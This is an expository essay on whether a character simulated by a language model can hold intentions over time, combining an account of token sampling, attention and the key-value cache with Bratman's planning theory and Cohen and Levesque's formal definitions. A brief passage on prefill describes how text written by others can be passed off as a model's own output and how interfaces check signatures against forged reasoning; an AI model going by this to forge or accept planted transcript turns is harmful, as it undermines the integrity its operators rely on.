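# Whether a character simulated by a language model can hold intentions over time

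## How a language model produces a character one token at a time

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Such models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as invented people in games, companion apps and interactive fiction. The user writes one side of the exchange, and the model generates the words and actions of the other side, a simulated character or simulacrum. These characters make plans, keep secrets and announce decisions, so people naturally describe them as intending things. But a person who intends to leave tomorrow does more than say so. Michael Bratman's planning theory of agency, a standard account in philosophy, treats an intention as a commitment that persists and constrains later choices. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a simulated character can have such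 a commitment, and much of their disagreement concerns how the model produces the character's words.

### From text to the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose a story about Mara, the captain of a merchant ship, breaks off at "We sail at". One run of the network over that text, called a forward pass, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. It might give 60% to "dawn", 15% to "noon" and small amounts to thousands of others. In notation, the network computes P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of token n+1 given tokens 1 to n.

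The forward pass gives each possible next token a probability. A separate and much simpler step, sampling, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The program that runs the model adds this token to the end of the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the possibilities as a tree, in which every candidate token opens a branch and sampling follows a single path. Mara may therefore sail at dawn on one run and at noon on another, even though the starting text and the network are the same. Developers can reduce the randomness, for instance with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. However, recent Claude models reject requests that change the sampling settings, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*.

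The network can draw only on its trained weights and the transcript. The transcript contains a scene-setting prompt (which the user may never see), the user's messages and the character's earlier words. Each request to a model is "independent and stateless", according to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, so the calling program resends the whole history, including the model's replies, with every new message. OpenAI can also store the history on its servers, but the earlier text is still part of the input to each request.

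The weights come from two stages of training, which Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network predicts the next token well across trillions of words of text and code. Posttraining then adapts the network to conversation, using example dialogues and human rankings of replies. Millière and Buckner also warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, in which people infer from the fact that pretraining rewarded next-token prediction that the system does nothing but predict tokens. The warning applies to Mara. The network produces her words one at a time, as people do when they speak, but this doesn't tell us what happens in the network between one word and the next.

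### The model and the character

The model is the network, and Mara is the captain whose lines it generates. Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the simulator, which is the base model (the network before posttraining) together with sampling and a user interface, from the simulacra, which are the characters and exist only while the simulator runs. On this account the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals, not even simulated ones, but a simulacrum can appear to have them to the extent that the role-play is convincing. Many possible Maras fit the opening lines of a story, some cautious and some reckless. The model does not settle on one well-defined Mara in advance, and each further line rules some of them out, a process Shanahan and colleagues compare to improvised theatre. Posttraining complicates this somewhat, because a commercial chatbot comes with a default character, the helpful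 assistant, which can in turn play Mara.

A single network can write the lines of Mara, the first mate and the narrator within one transcript, so a number computed inside it while Mara is speaking does not necessarily belong to her. Conclusions about the network also do not automatically apply to the character. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) concludes that language models are not autonomous agents, partly because a model is not the product of its own activity and does not generate its own goals. Even if this is right, one can still ask whether Mara intends to sail, much as one can ask whether a captain in a novel does without attributing intentions to the printed page.

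### What one token passes to the next

When the network moves on to the token after "dawn", two things carry over from the previous step: the word "dawn" itself, which is now part of the text, and the stored activations, which are numbers the network computed internally while processing earlier tokens. The network uses these numbers to process later tokens through a mechanism called attention.

A model is a stack of layers, and at each layer every token has its own vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, write out what happens there. Fixed weight matrices turn each token's vector into three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. The network compares the query q of the current token p with the key k of every token j up to and including p, and uses the results to mix the values v:

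weight(p, j) = softmax over j of (qₚ · kⱼ / √d)

input to token p = the sum over j of weight(p, j) × vⱼ

Here d is the length of a key, and softmax is a function that turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The network adds the mixture to the current token's vector, processes that vector separately from the other tokens' vectors, and passes the result to the next layer. If Mara said thirty lines ago that the tide turns at five, the forward pass that follows "We sail at" can use the activations from her remark, and it gives them more weight the better the query matches their keys.

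Information can travel only forward in the text and upward through the layers. What the network has computed by layer 20 for one token can feed layer 21 for that token and all later ones, but it cannot reach layer 5, and a later word cannot alter the activations of an earlier one. Information can return to the bottom layer only through sampling, in which the model draws a token from the top layer's probabilities and takes it as input on the next pass. Sampling passes on only one vocabulary entry per step, while attention passes on much more. For Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model, Qasim and colleagues count 136 kilobytes of stored keys and values for each token of text.

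The stored keys and values are called the cache. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the network fills the cache in a single pass over the prompt and then appends one entry per layer for every token it generates. Without a cache, the network would have to recompute all the earlier activations for each new token. The result would be the same, because the weights do not change and a token's activations depend only on the text up to that token.

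Qasim and colleagues checked this on six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. Each model generated 30 tokens twice under greedy decoding, once with the cache and once by processing the entire text from scratch at every step. The outputs were identical in all six, and recomputation took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. They also ran two questions through a model, one about the capital of Australia and one about the language spoken in France, and overwrote the activations of the second run with those of the first. The model answered "Canberra", whichever layer they chose for the swap. These results are expected from the equations, but they confirm that the network has nowhere else to hold information about the conversation. In layers that attend only to a sliding window of recent text, however, a simplified recomputation gets the positions wrong, and Gemma's accuracy on a multiple-choice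 test fell from 49.2% to 25%, which is chance.

Rounding can make the results with and without a cache differ slightly. The computer adds up long sums in a different order in each case, and at low numerical precision the order affects the last digits. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared the two procedures in three models on 600 mathematics problems each. A little over 1% of tokens differed with 16-bit numbers, and none differed with 32-bit numbers. The paper also reports that every pair of outputs diverged in a larger 16-bit run, which is hard to reconcile with the identical outputs of Qasim and colleagues. The comparison between precisions is the better guide because it changes only the precision. Rounding can change which word is chosen when "dawn" and "noon" are almost equally likely, but it doesn't give the cache any content of its own.

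Everything in the cache is thus determined by the transcript and the weights, and some argue from this that the model only processes the text afresh for each token. The random draw is not determined by the earlier text, but its result is added to the transcript as a token.

### Hidden reasoning

Many current models generate a stretch of working text before they reply. The program samples and appends these tokens as it does any others, and the model conditions later tokens on them. Shanahan and colleagues noted in 2023 that a hidden monologue like this could record the secret object in a game of twenty questions. Without such a record, the model makes up the object as it goes along. Hidden reasoning differs from ordinary text in who can see it and how long it stays in the transcript.

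Readers of Claude's output never see its raw reasoning. Depending on the settings, Anthropic returns either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on its recent models. It also returns the full reasoning in encrypted form, so that the developer's program can send it back with the next message. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and offers optional summaries, according to its *Reasoning models*.

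AI companies changed how they handle a model's reasoning between turns during 2026. As of June, OpenAI still described carrying messages over from one step of a conversation to the next, but not reasoning tokens. Its models from GPT-5.6 on reuse the reasoning from all earlier turns by default, while older models use only the current turn's (OpenAI, *Model guidance*). Anthropic's Claude models have kept earlier reasoning since Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. For older versions, the interface removes it when the user sends a new message. Google made the same change with Gemini 3.5 Flash, provided that the developer returns the encrypted reasoning with the rest of the history (Google, *Thought Signatures*). All three companies let developers discard the reasoning, for example to save money.

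Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* lists circumstances in which a conversation can also lose earlier reasoning without anyone asking to remove it. If a conversation moves from the model Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, the second model cannot read the first one's reasoning, so it answers without it. With some models, moving the conversation to another customer account has the same effect.

Once a block of reasoning is removed, the model processes the conversation as though the reasoning had never existed. The cached activations for the visible words after it drew on the reasoning, but removing the block invalidates the cache from that point onward, so the network recomputes those activations from the shorter text. The reasoning can then influence the model only through the visible words it helped to produce.

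A bug in the spring of 2026 gave an idea of what happens when a model loses its earlier reasoning. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, but the bug cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude seemed "forgetful and repetitive" to users until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. The model kept working on its tasks but, according to InfoQ (2026), "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen its current approach".

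### Prefill

The calling program supplies the transcript, so whoever controls the program can write parts of it. Prefill is text that someone else writes for the character and presents to the model as its own output. Often "prefill" refers only to the opening of a reply, which the model then has to continue. (Engineers also use "prefilling" for the first pass over a prompt, which is unrelated.) Claude models from version 4.6 on do not accept requests that end with such an opening. Earlier turns are less protected, because Anthropic allows developers to add, as ordinary text, a turn that another company's model wrote. Hidden reasoning is harder to forge because the interface checks an encrypted signature. On the newest Claude models, it also checks that everything before the reasoning is unchanged. If someone has rewritten an earlier message, the request fails or the reasoning after that message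 is removed.

### Mara and the sailor

Suppose the plan is for Mara, a ship's captain, to sail at dawn without telling the crew. Many turns later, the user, playing a sailor, asks her what tomorrow will bring. A captain with this plan would probably dodge the question or lie, so her answer alone is weak evidence of whether she has it. It would also help to know whether she has the water casks filled overnight and where the ship is at sunrise. The story has four versions, which differ in whether and how the plan entered the transcript.

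1. Mara wrote the plan in an earlier turn. Her log has an entry to the effect that the ship sails at dawn and the crew is not to know. The entry is still in the transcript when the sailor asks, and every token of her answer can read it.
2. The plan appeared only in hidden reasoning, which has since dropped out. All that Mara did in the visible text was to order the casks filled by midnight. The order remains in the transcript and the reason for it does not.
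3. Mara said "I have decided", and never said what. There was no hidden reasoning. The answer to the sailor can read the activations at those three words, but no token anywhere names an hour.
4. Someone else inserted the plan as Mara's words. The log entry is there, as in the first version, but the user or a developer typed it.

If the log entries and the rest of the transcript are identical in the first and fourth versions, the network receives the same input and computes the same probabilities for Mara's answer, up to rounding. Any difference between a captain who made the plan and one who had it written for her must then be in how the text was produced. The second version can likewise be paired with a story in which Mara gave the same order about the casks without a plan. The model cannot tell these two stories apart when the sailor asks his question.

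## What an intention does over time, according to the planning theory

Mara can cut a rope intentionally, and she can also intend tonight to sail tomorrow. Philosophers have often started with cases like the rope. On their account, she cuts it intentionally because she wants the boat free and believes that cutting the rope will free it, so her intention is just a desire and a belief that stand in the right relation to the act. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman starts instead with cases like tomorrow's voyage. He treats intentions as elements of partial plans and asks what such plans do in a person's reasoning and conduct. He describes intention by its roles, so we can ask, without first settling what intentions are made of, whether anything in Mara's case has the same roles.

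### Intention, desire and prediction

Mara may want to sail at dawn and to attend her sister's wedding on shore at noon. She makes no mistake in wanting both, even if she knows that she can't have both. Bratman (2017) points out in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* that people commonly have ends they know they cannot achieve together, whereas their intentions have to fit together. When Mara deliberates, a desire is only one consideration among others. Once she intends to sail, she treats the question of whether to go as closed and can work out how. When she sees that dawn has come, she will normally at least try to leave, while a mere desire to leave might be outweighed by a stronger desire to stay in bed.

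Intending to do something also requires finding a way to do it, which predicting it does not. If Mara intends to sail, she has to find the means. She may be certain that she will be seasick by noon without intending to be, and she can take ginger to prevent it. This difference matters for a language model, because a 60% probability of "dawn" after "We sail at" may reflect only how often ships in stories leave at dawn, and even a 99% probability would not by itself show that anyone had decided to sail then.

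Intentions still depend on beliefs, because Mara cannot rationally intend to sail at dawn while believing that she can't. Some philosophers, including Kieran Setiya, go further and derive the norms on intention from the norms on belief, a view known as cognitivism. Bratman rejects cognitivism in *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* (2009).

### How a partial plan works

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives the example of a trip home. He intends to fly to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The intention settles whether he is going, and it creates the problem of how to get to the airport. An afternoon limousine would solve the problem, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules out the limousine without weighing its merits. A cab or a bus after the meeting would fit his plans, so he weighs the speed and convenience of each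 against its cost. If he decides on a cab at six, he will normally go and look for one at six.

Earlier plans determine which options an agent considers, and ordinary desires and beliefs determine which of those the agent picks. Bratman calls the first effect a filter of admissibility. If Mara intends to sail at dawn, she has to get the water casks filled and the anchor up in time. She can choose which of two crews fills the casks, but she cannot give both crews leave until noon.

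Bratman holds that three norms govern plans of this kind:

- **Consistency.** A person's plans must be consistent with one another and with her beliefs. Mara cannot plan to sail at dawn and to meet the harbour master on shore an hour later.
- **Means-end coherence.** She must fill in a plan with means and preliminary steps by the time she believes they are needed. If the casks take six hours to fill and dawn is six hours away, she has to give the order now. She can leave the choice of helmsman until morning.
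- **Stability.** She should not keep reopening the question. Plans are revocable, but the default is to leave them alone.

In his 2017 paper, Bratman expects an intention to persist, to shape what he thinks and does in the meantime, and to become an updated intention when the moment comes. He does not expect it to "reach its ghostly hand over time" and shape a later action directly. At dawn Mara would intend to sail *now*, as a way of following through on what she decided the night before.

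The captain could also ensure that the ship leaves at dawn by ordering the mate to cast off then, whatever she says at the time. Ulysses did something similar when he had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the sirens' song. Bratman counts this as managing oneself over time but not as governing oneself, because Ulysses prevented his later self from choosing. A ship's leaving on schedule is therefore weak evidence that the captain's intention lasted until morning.

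### Why limited agents need plans

Deliberation takes time, and people often have little of it when they have to act, so they can't leave every decision to the last moment, as a being with unlimited time and attention could. By deciding in advance, they can let careful thought on a quiet evening guide what they do on a hectic morning. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) applied this idea to artificial intelligence by designing a reasoning system for an agent with limited resources. A major function of the agent's plans is to limit how much further reasoning it has to do.

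Plans also help people coordinate. Others can arrange to meet someone for lunch if they know that she rarely changes her mind about such things. Plans help a person coordinate her own actions over time, too. She has more reason to start a book, which takes early sacrifices, if she can count on herself to continue.

Some of this also applies to language models. A forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers, and longer deliberation takes more tokens, so a model cannot work everything out afresh at each word. Plans would therefore be useful to it, but this doesn't show that it has any.

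### When to reconsider

The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, a judgment of what is best given what one knows now. On this view, if Mara turns out to be wrong about her situation, she has no general reason to do what she intended. Bratman thinks the comparison leaves out something important, and distinguishes several kinds of new information a person might get between deciding and acting.

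If Mara learns that a chain will close the harbour until noon, she has to reconsider, because she now believes that she cannot sail at dawn. If she learns that the dawn tide will be even better than she thought, she has no reason to reconsider. Now suppose something between these two cases happens, and a merchant offers her a small fee to wait until ten. She could still sail at dawn, but waiting has become more attractive. If she would still choose dawn after reconsidering, her plan is stable simply because her reasons for it are still good enough. But she might find that ten o'clock is now slightly better. To find out, she would have to check the new hour against the tide, the pilot and the water supply, and she might upset arrangements that depend on sailing at dawn. The fee may not be worth that trouble.

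In such a case it can be reasonable for Mara to sail at dawn, even though a captain with the same information and desires who had not yet decided would reasonably choose to sail at ten. For Bratman, the distinctive commitment of an intention is that the earlier decision affects what it is reasonable to do now, beyond the effect of the original reasons.

People rarely deliberate about whether to reconsider an intention, and someone who did so regularly would keep getting stuck. Mostly, people rely on habit, including a sense of what stands out and what counts as a problem. Mara may hear of the fee, feel no need to reconsider, and go on checking the ropes. According to Bratman, her habits of reconsideration are reasonable if, over the long run, they do enough to help her get what she rationally wants, counting the benefits of being someone others can rely on. If they are, and she had good grounds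 for her original decision, it is reasonable for her to keep the intention and act on it.

This two-step account faces a version of a well-known objection to rule utilitarianism. J. J. C. Smart asked why anyone who follows a rule for the sake of its good consequences should keep to it when breaking it would clearly do more good. Smart called this "superstitious rule-worship", and Bratman has to avoid an equivalent worship of habit. Bratman therefore holds that if it is obvious to Mara that reconsidering would be worthwhile, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgment, she must reconsider, whatever her habits. For example, if the merchant offers a fortune, she should at least think about it.

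A puzzle by Gregory Kavka shows a consequence of this restriction. A billionaire will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes some sickness but no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon there is nothing left to gain from drinking. Edward McClennen argues that one should drink anyway, because only a person who sticks to such plans can win the money. Bratman disagrees, because by then the agent can plainly see that she should not drink. But he suggests that McClennen's policy may suit a machine. An engineer who wants a machine to do well in the long run can build in a policy of sticking to plans, since the engineer doesn't also have to decide whether to drink. A simulated character like Mara resembles this machine in that how readily she changes her mind depends more on training and the prompt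 than on her own reflection.

Intentions may also be stable for a simpler reason than habit. *Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions* (1992), a comment on Bratman's paper, explains their stability as a by-product of the order in which a system takes up its cognitive tasks. While Mara is busy with the ropes, she isn't rethinking the voyage. Any system that takes time to reason would show some of this effect, so a plan that lasts only because nothing has reopened the question is weak evidence of commitment. The evidence is stronger if the plan survives news that favours the alternative.

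### Cohen and Levesque's definition

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, turned parts of Bratman's theory into formal logic, partly as a specification for artificial agents. They define commitment by the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. A persistent goal of agent x to bring about p is:

P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE[ BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p) ]

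The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not", BEL means belief, and □ means "from now on, always". LATER p means that p is false now and will be true at some point. BEFORE[A, B] means that if B ever comes true, A comes true first. The whole formula means that x has the goal that p will come true, believes that p is not true yet, and will not drop the goal before believing either that p has come true or that it never will.

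Let p be "Mara's ship has left harbour at dawn tomorrow". At midnight she has this goal and believes that the ship is still in harbour. If she is committed, she keeps the goal until she believes that the ship has left or that it will not leave at dawn. She could therefore drop the goal if she learned of the chain across the harbour mouth, or if she woke at nine and found the ship still at anchor, but not because of the merchant's fee, however large it was.

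To get from a persistent goal to an intention, Cohen and Levesque add a condition about how the goal comes true:

INTEND(x, a) = P-GOAL(x, DONE(x, BEL(x, HAPPENS a)?; a))

Here a is an action, and the question mark and semicolon mean that x does a immediately after believing that a is about to happen. If the anchor cable snaps and the tide carries the ship out at dawn while Mara is asleep, she hasn't done what she intended.

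Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, call an agent who meets the basic definition "fanatically" committed. They also give a version with an escape condition q, which states the agent's reason for having the goal. Under this version, if Mara is sailing because grain fetches a high price across the bay, she can drop the plan when she learns the price has collapsed.

Singh (1991) argues in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* that this still makes an intention too hard to give up. In his example, Joe intends to go to Mars because he wants to be in the history books. When he realises what the training involves, he no longer wants to go. He still wants to be in the history books and still believes he could get to Mars, so under the definition he would have to keep intending to go.

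Singh also objects that Cohen and Levesque identify commitment with mere persistence. If an agent keeps a goal only because it is still worth having, the agent has to deliberate about it from moment to moment, and the intention saves no effort. Cohen and Levesque's formula would be true both of a captain who reopened the question every minute and chose dawn every time, and of one who decided once and left the matter alone. Bratman's theory distinguishes the two captains, and the difference is important for a model that computes each token from the whole transcript.

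Singh proposes measuring an agent's commitment to a goal by how much effort or risk she would accept before reconsidering it. A captain who would hire one extra hand to be ready by dawn is less committed than one who would hire ten. In Singh's proposal, the level of commitment depends on how useful the agent expects the goal to be, and once she has set it, she doesn't need to keep revisiting it.

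Singh later found more technical faults in the theory, which Creel, Menzel and Ioerger try to repair in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2007). One is that, under the theory, an agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because she has to believe that she has not yet done what she intends. Mara could not deliberately ring the ship's bell a second time. Creel and colleagues solve this by tying each action to a different expected outcome. Another fault is that, under certain assumptions, a persistent goal will come true even if the agent never acts on it. They fix this by assuming that agents do not put off acting forever. The original definition is therefore most useful for stating precisely when a commitment ends, and Bratman's theory remains the better guide to what an intention does before then.

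### Do plans add any reasons?

Suppose Mara has decided to sail for poor reasons. If the decision gives her a new reason to sail, she can make a foolish voyage more reasonable just by deciding on it, which seems absurd. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. But if the decision gives her no reason, it is hard to see why she should stick to it just because she made it, rather than ignore it and weigh the reasons for and against sailing. Hugh McCann raised an early version of this challenge in 1991, and Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny developed it into the claim that the supposed norms on plans are a myth. Kolodny asked why anyone should care about mere "psychic tidiness".

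Bratman's earlier answer was that plans provide what he calls framework reasons, which shape the options a person should consider. These reasons have force because planning generally helps people get what they rationally want. This explains why Mara should be the kind of person who makes plans, but it doesn't fully explain why she should keep this plan when doing so brings no benefit. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman accepts that the practical argument needs a supplement.

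Bratman finds one in the idea of a person governing their own life over time. He takes an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a young man has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The man cannot rank the two, so either choice would be reasonable. He decides to stay, but later reconsiders and decides to fight. At each moment he acts on something he values and so governs himself. But Bratman argues that the man, by shuffling from one decision to the other, breaks the connections between earlier and later plans that self-government over time requires. If the man cares about governing his life over time, he has a reason to stay with his mother that he did not have before he decided to stay.

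Bratman compares following through on a decision to acting together with other people, such as the generations who built a cathedral. Each generation took over a partly finished plan and continued it, much as a person continues her own earlier work when she follows through. The comparison is meant to explain why the connections between a person's earlier and later actions matter to her more than tidiness would. The reply is limited, because other concerns can outweigh the wish to govern one's life over time, and someone without that wish would not yet have this reason to follow through.

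Kolodny's challenge therefore remains serious for anyone who wants to show that people *ought* to stick to their plans. It is a much weaker objection to Bratman's description of what plans do. Even if a decision adds no reason, people make decisions that settle questions and limit their later choices, and one can ask whether a simulated character does the same. Bratman's reply is harder to extend to Mara, because it assumes that a single agent decides in the evening and acts in the morning. Some philosophers doubt that being the same agent over time matters for rationality, even in humans, since on their "time-slice" views what a person should do now depends only on her present mental states.

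### Four tests

Bratman's theory suggests four tests for any state that someone proposes to call Mara's intention to sail at dawn.

1. **Does it settle the matter?** Mara should treat the question of whether to sail as closed and move on to how. It is not enough that dawn is the most probable answer if someone asks her.
2. **Does it persist?** What she does at dawn should come from the decision she made in the evening, by way of a state that has lasted and been updated. A captain who makes up her mind afresh each time and always arrives at dawn would fail this test.
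3. **Does it constrain other choices?** She should look for means, such as filling the casks, and rule out whatever conflicts with sailing, such as breakfast on shore. This should show in parts of the story where nobody mentions the voyage.
4. **Does it resist reconsideration?** News that would tip an undecided captain slightly towards ten o'clock should often leave Mara's plan in place. She should still give it up if the harbour is closed, and rethink it if waiting is obviously better. A captain who kept to her plan whatever happened would be stubborn, which Bratman distinguishes from being reasonably committed.

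## The view that each token only reads the text afresh

Bratman expects an intention to last from the decision to the act. The most direct objection to crediting Mara with an intention is that only the text lasts. At each token, the network infers what kind of captain the transcript describes and what she would probably say next, then starts again with a transcript one token longer. On this view, the model produces a series of readings of Mara that agree because they are based on nearly the same text, not because she keeps a plan overnight.

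### Twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues argue for much of this view with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then starts guessing. A human player would pick something, say a stapler, and answer each question by thinking about staplers. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the model picks nothing and generates each answer to fit the ones already in the transcript. If the answers so far are that the object is metal and smaller than a shoebox, it could still be a stapler, a spoon or a tin opener. A further answer that it has moving parts rules out the spoon. Shanahan and colleagues describe the remaining objects as existing "in superposition", and each answer shrinks the set.

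When the user gives up the guessing game, the model names an object, perhaps a stapler. Many interfaces let the user regenerate a reply, which discards it and samples a new one from the same transcript. The new reply may name a tin opener, which fits all the earlier answers just as well. Shanahan and colleagues argue that this could not happen if the model had thought of a stapler at the start.

They think the transcript leaves the character unsettled, just as it does the object. Suppose a customs officer stops Mara's ship. She bribes him on one run and cuts his boat adrift on another, and both fit everything she has done so far. This strengthens the objection, because if the transcript has not settled which captain she is, it is hard to say whose plan the voyage would be.

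The regeneration test can mislead. If the network gives the stapler a probability of 97%, about one regeneration in 33 will name something else, even though the object was almost settled. A model that names the stapler every time may not have chosen it for this game, because it might name a stapler in any game. Researchers have since run many guessing games to separate these possibilities. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network represents the possible characters internally. They use "superposition" to describe how the model behaves, so the term does not rule out an internal state that favours one object.

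### Starting from the text every time

The writer Gwern Branwen claims more generally that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, work mathematically as if they were processing the text for the first time before each token. On this view, the model keeps no record of having predicted the previous token.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to a person in a room with a problem written on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds her memory returns to what it was when she walked in. In each interval she can read the board and add one word. She can still solve a long problem if she writes down intermediate results. Mara's log entry about sailing at dawn is like a note on the whiteboard. When dawn comes, the network processes the entry and generates what a captain who had written it would do, but nobody recalls making the decision.

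Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, draw a similar conclusion about language-model agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks. They argue that these are not normal agents. An agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, remain the same agent during a run and from one run to the next, and avoid contradicting itself. They think language models make all of this doubtful because the models keep no record between calls, can answer the same prompt differently, may react strongly to small changes of wording, and receive everything as text. If a program shortens Mara's story and drops the log entry, her plan is lost too, whereas a human captain's plan does not depend on how someone else summarises her evening. Perrier and Bennett argue that an external memory store does not solve the problem, because it only adds text to the next prompt, and the next output can still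 contradict that text.

They consider the objection that people are inconsistent too, and reply that a person persists however anyone describes her. They also accept that how much the instability matters is largely an empirical question. Most of their complaints are in fact about reliability, which comes in degrees. A fickle captain has plans for as long as they last. Only the claim that models keep no state would rule out plans altogether, and it can be set out as an argument:

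1. The probabilities for Mara's next token depend only on the weights and the transcript.
2. So the network carries no state from one token to the next, and works out its state anew each time.
3. An intention must persist from the decision to the act.
4. A state that the network works out anew each time does not persist, even if it always comes out the same.
5. Therefore Mara has no intentions.

### What the network keeps

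For an ordinary transformer, the probabilities do depend only on the weights and the transcript, apart from rounding. But *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes a model that updates an additional hidden state as it runs, so an observation can affect later predictions even after it is no longer in the input text. The argument would not apply to a character that such a model generates.

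Even in an ordinary transformer, the fact that each output depends only on past inputs doesn't show that the network carries nothing forward, because it leaves open what happens between input and output. Suppose two ship's mates are counting barrels as they come aboard. One keeps a running total in his head, while the other forgets the total each time and recounts the whole pile. After each barrel both report the same number, which depends only on the pile, but the first mate still carries a total forward. The essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares a model's weights and conversation history to a person's brain structure and everything she has ever perceived. If her brain structure and past perceptions together determined what she did next, we would not conclude that she had no memory.

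With a cache, the network keeps its activations for Mara's log entry. Levy and colleagues are right that the network could recompute them from the tokens, but in normal use it doesn't.

However, later tokens can read the activations stored in the cache but not change them, so a state that the network revised at every token would have to move up a layer each time and would soon run out of layers. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found that a model gets round this limit by going back to the instructions. They gave a 64-layer coding model prompts listing two to four small programming tasks. While the model wrote the code for a task, they could detect in its activations which task it was working on. This signal often lasted for more than 30 tokens, but it became readable only at about layer 40, and the remaining 24 layers were too few to pass it up one layer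 per token for that long.

To find out where the signal came from, Sen Sharma and colleagues took two prompts with the same completed tasks but different next tasks. They replaced part of the model's stored information about the task list in one prompt with the corresponding part from the other. In about 94% of cases, the model then wrote code for the other prompt's next task. The researchers conclude that the model frequently rereads the goal, compares it with the progress so far, and does what remains, rather than forming the goal once and carrying it forward.

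This experiment supports the view that the model keeps going back to the text, but it also shows that "afresh" is misleading. The words of the task list stayed the same and only the stored activations changed, yet the model followed the activations. It had interpreted the list once and was looking up the result instead of interpreting the list again. The user supplied the goal, though, so the experiment does not show that a character can form one.

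The evidence for fresh computation is better for things that change during a story. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), a model read about several boxes and the operations that changed their contents, and then had to state what was in one of them. The researchers checked whether the box's earlier states appeared in order, layer by layer, in the model's activations at the last token. The states did not appear this way, which suggests that the model worked out the answer from all the relevant operations in parallel. If Mara changed the hour of sailing five times, the model might likewise work out the current hour only when the sailor asked. The experiment used a simple puzzle and a fairly small model, CodeLlama-13B, so it is only weak evidence about how models handle a character's plans.

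### Deleting the cache in mid-sentence

Suppose the server deletes the cache just after Mara has said "We sail at", rebuilds it from the saved tokens and continues. If an intention can't survive being recomputed, then Mara's intention, if she had one, ended when the cache was deleted, and a new one began before her next word.

A server that runs short of memory can interrupt a reply and discard its cache, as described in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023). To resume, it joins the tokens generated so far to the original prompt and processes the whole text in one pass. In *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how long such interruptions last by running 399 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with a median output of about 17,000 tokens, through three existing systems. More than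 a fifth of the replies stalled for over a minute, and about a sixth for over five minutes. In another test, one reply stopped for 21.5 seconds, produced 28 tokens and stopped again for 26.3 seconds.

Shi and colleagues built a system that copies the cache to another part of the computer's memory and later copies it back. If there isn't enough room for the copy, the system discards the cache and recomputes it. Someone who thinks that recomputing destroys an intention but copying preserves it would have to say that Mara's plan to sail depends on how much memory is free, even though she would say and do the same things either way. That is hard to square with Bratman's theory, which describes intentions by what they do. As Qasim and colleagues point out, the next-token probabilities depend on the network's activations at a given layer, however those activations came about, so an exact copy and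 an exact reconstruction would give the same probabilities. A reconstruction may differ in its last digits because of rounding, which Chodavarapu and Xu traced to the cache itself, but it would be implausible to identify Mara's plan with those differences.

The network uses the cache while it exists, even if the server could delete it without changing the output. A defender of the argument could answer that the cache was never important, since the text alone is enough to produce the same output. But this does not show that the cache plays no part when it is present. The defender could also appeal to causal history, since on Bratman's account the captain's conduct at dawn must come from her decision in the evening. After a deletion, though, the model's later output still comes from its earlier decision, through the words that decision produced. The defender then has to explain why a causal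 route through written words should count for less than one through stored numbers.

However, information can be lost when the server rebuilds the cache from a shorter text, as it does after the program has removed hidden reasoning. *DARIC* (2026) measures the effect of missing text in systems that process passages separately and then combine the results. In these systems, the activations differ from those the network would have computed if it had also processed the preceding text, and this limits the quality of the output. If the removed text held Mara's reason for having the casks filled, the loss of that information ends her plan.

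The cache can also preserve traces of deleted text. With Memento, a training method from Microsoft, a model summarises each block of its reasoning, and the system then deletes the block's entries from the cache. The model computes the summary's activations while it can still read the block, so they may contain information that the summary's words don't. Rebuilding the activations from the summary alone would lose any such information. The model can therefore depend on more than the text currently available to it.

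### Recomputing and reconsidering

A network that processes the whole transcript for every token can work out a state again without making the decision again, so it need not be like the captain who reopens the question every minute. Suppose the transcript includes the log entry "We sail at dawn, and the crew is not to know". The network may treat the hour as settled and go on to the casks, or it may give the entry little weight and work out from the tide and the cargo when a captain would sail. Both are possible with or without a cache.

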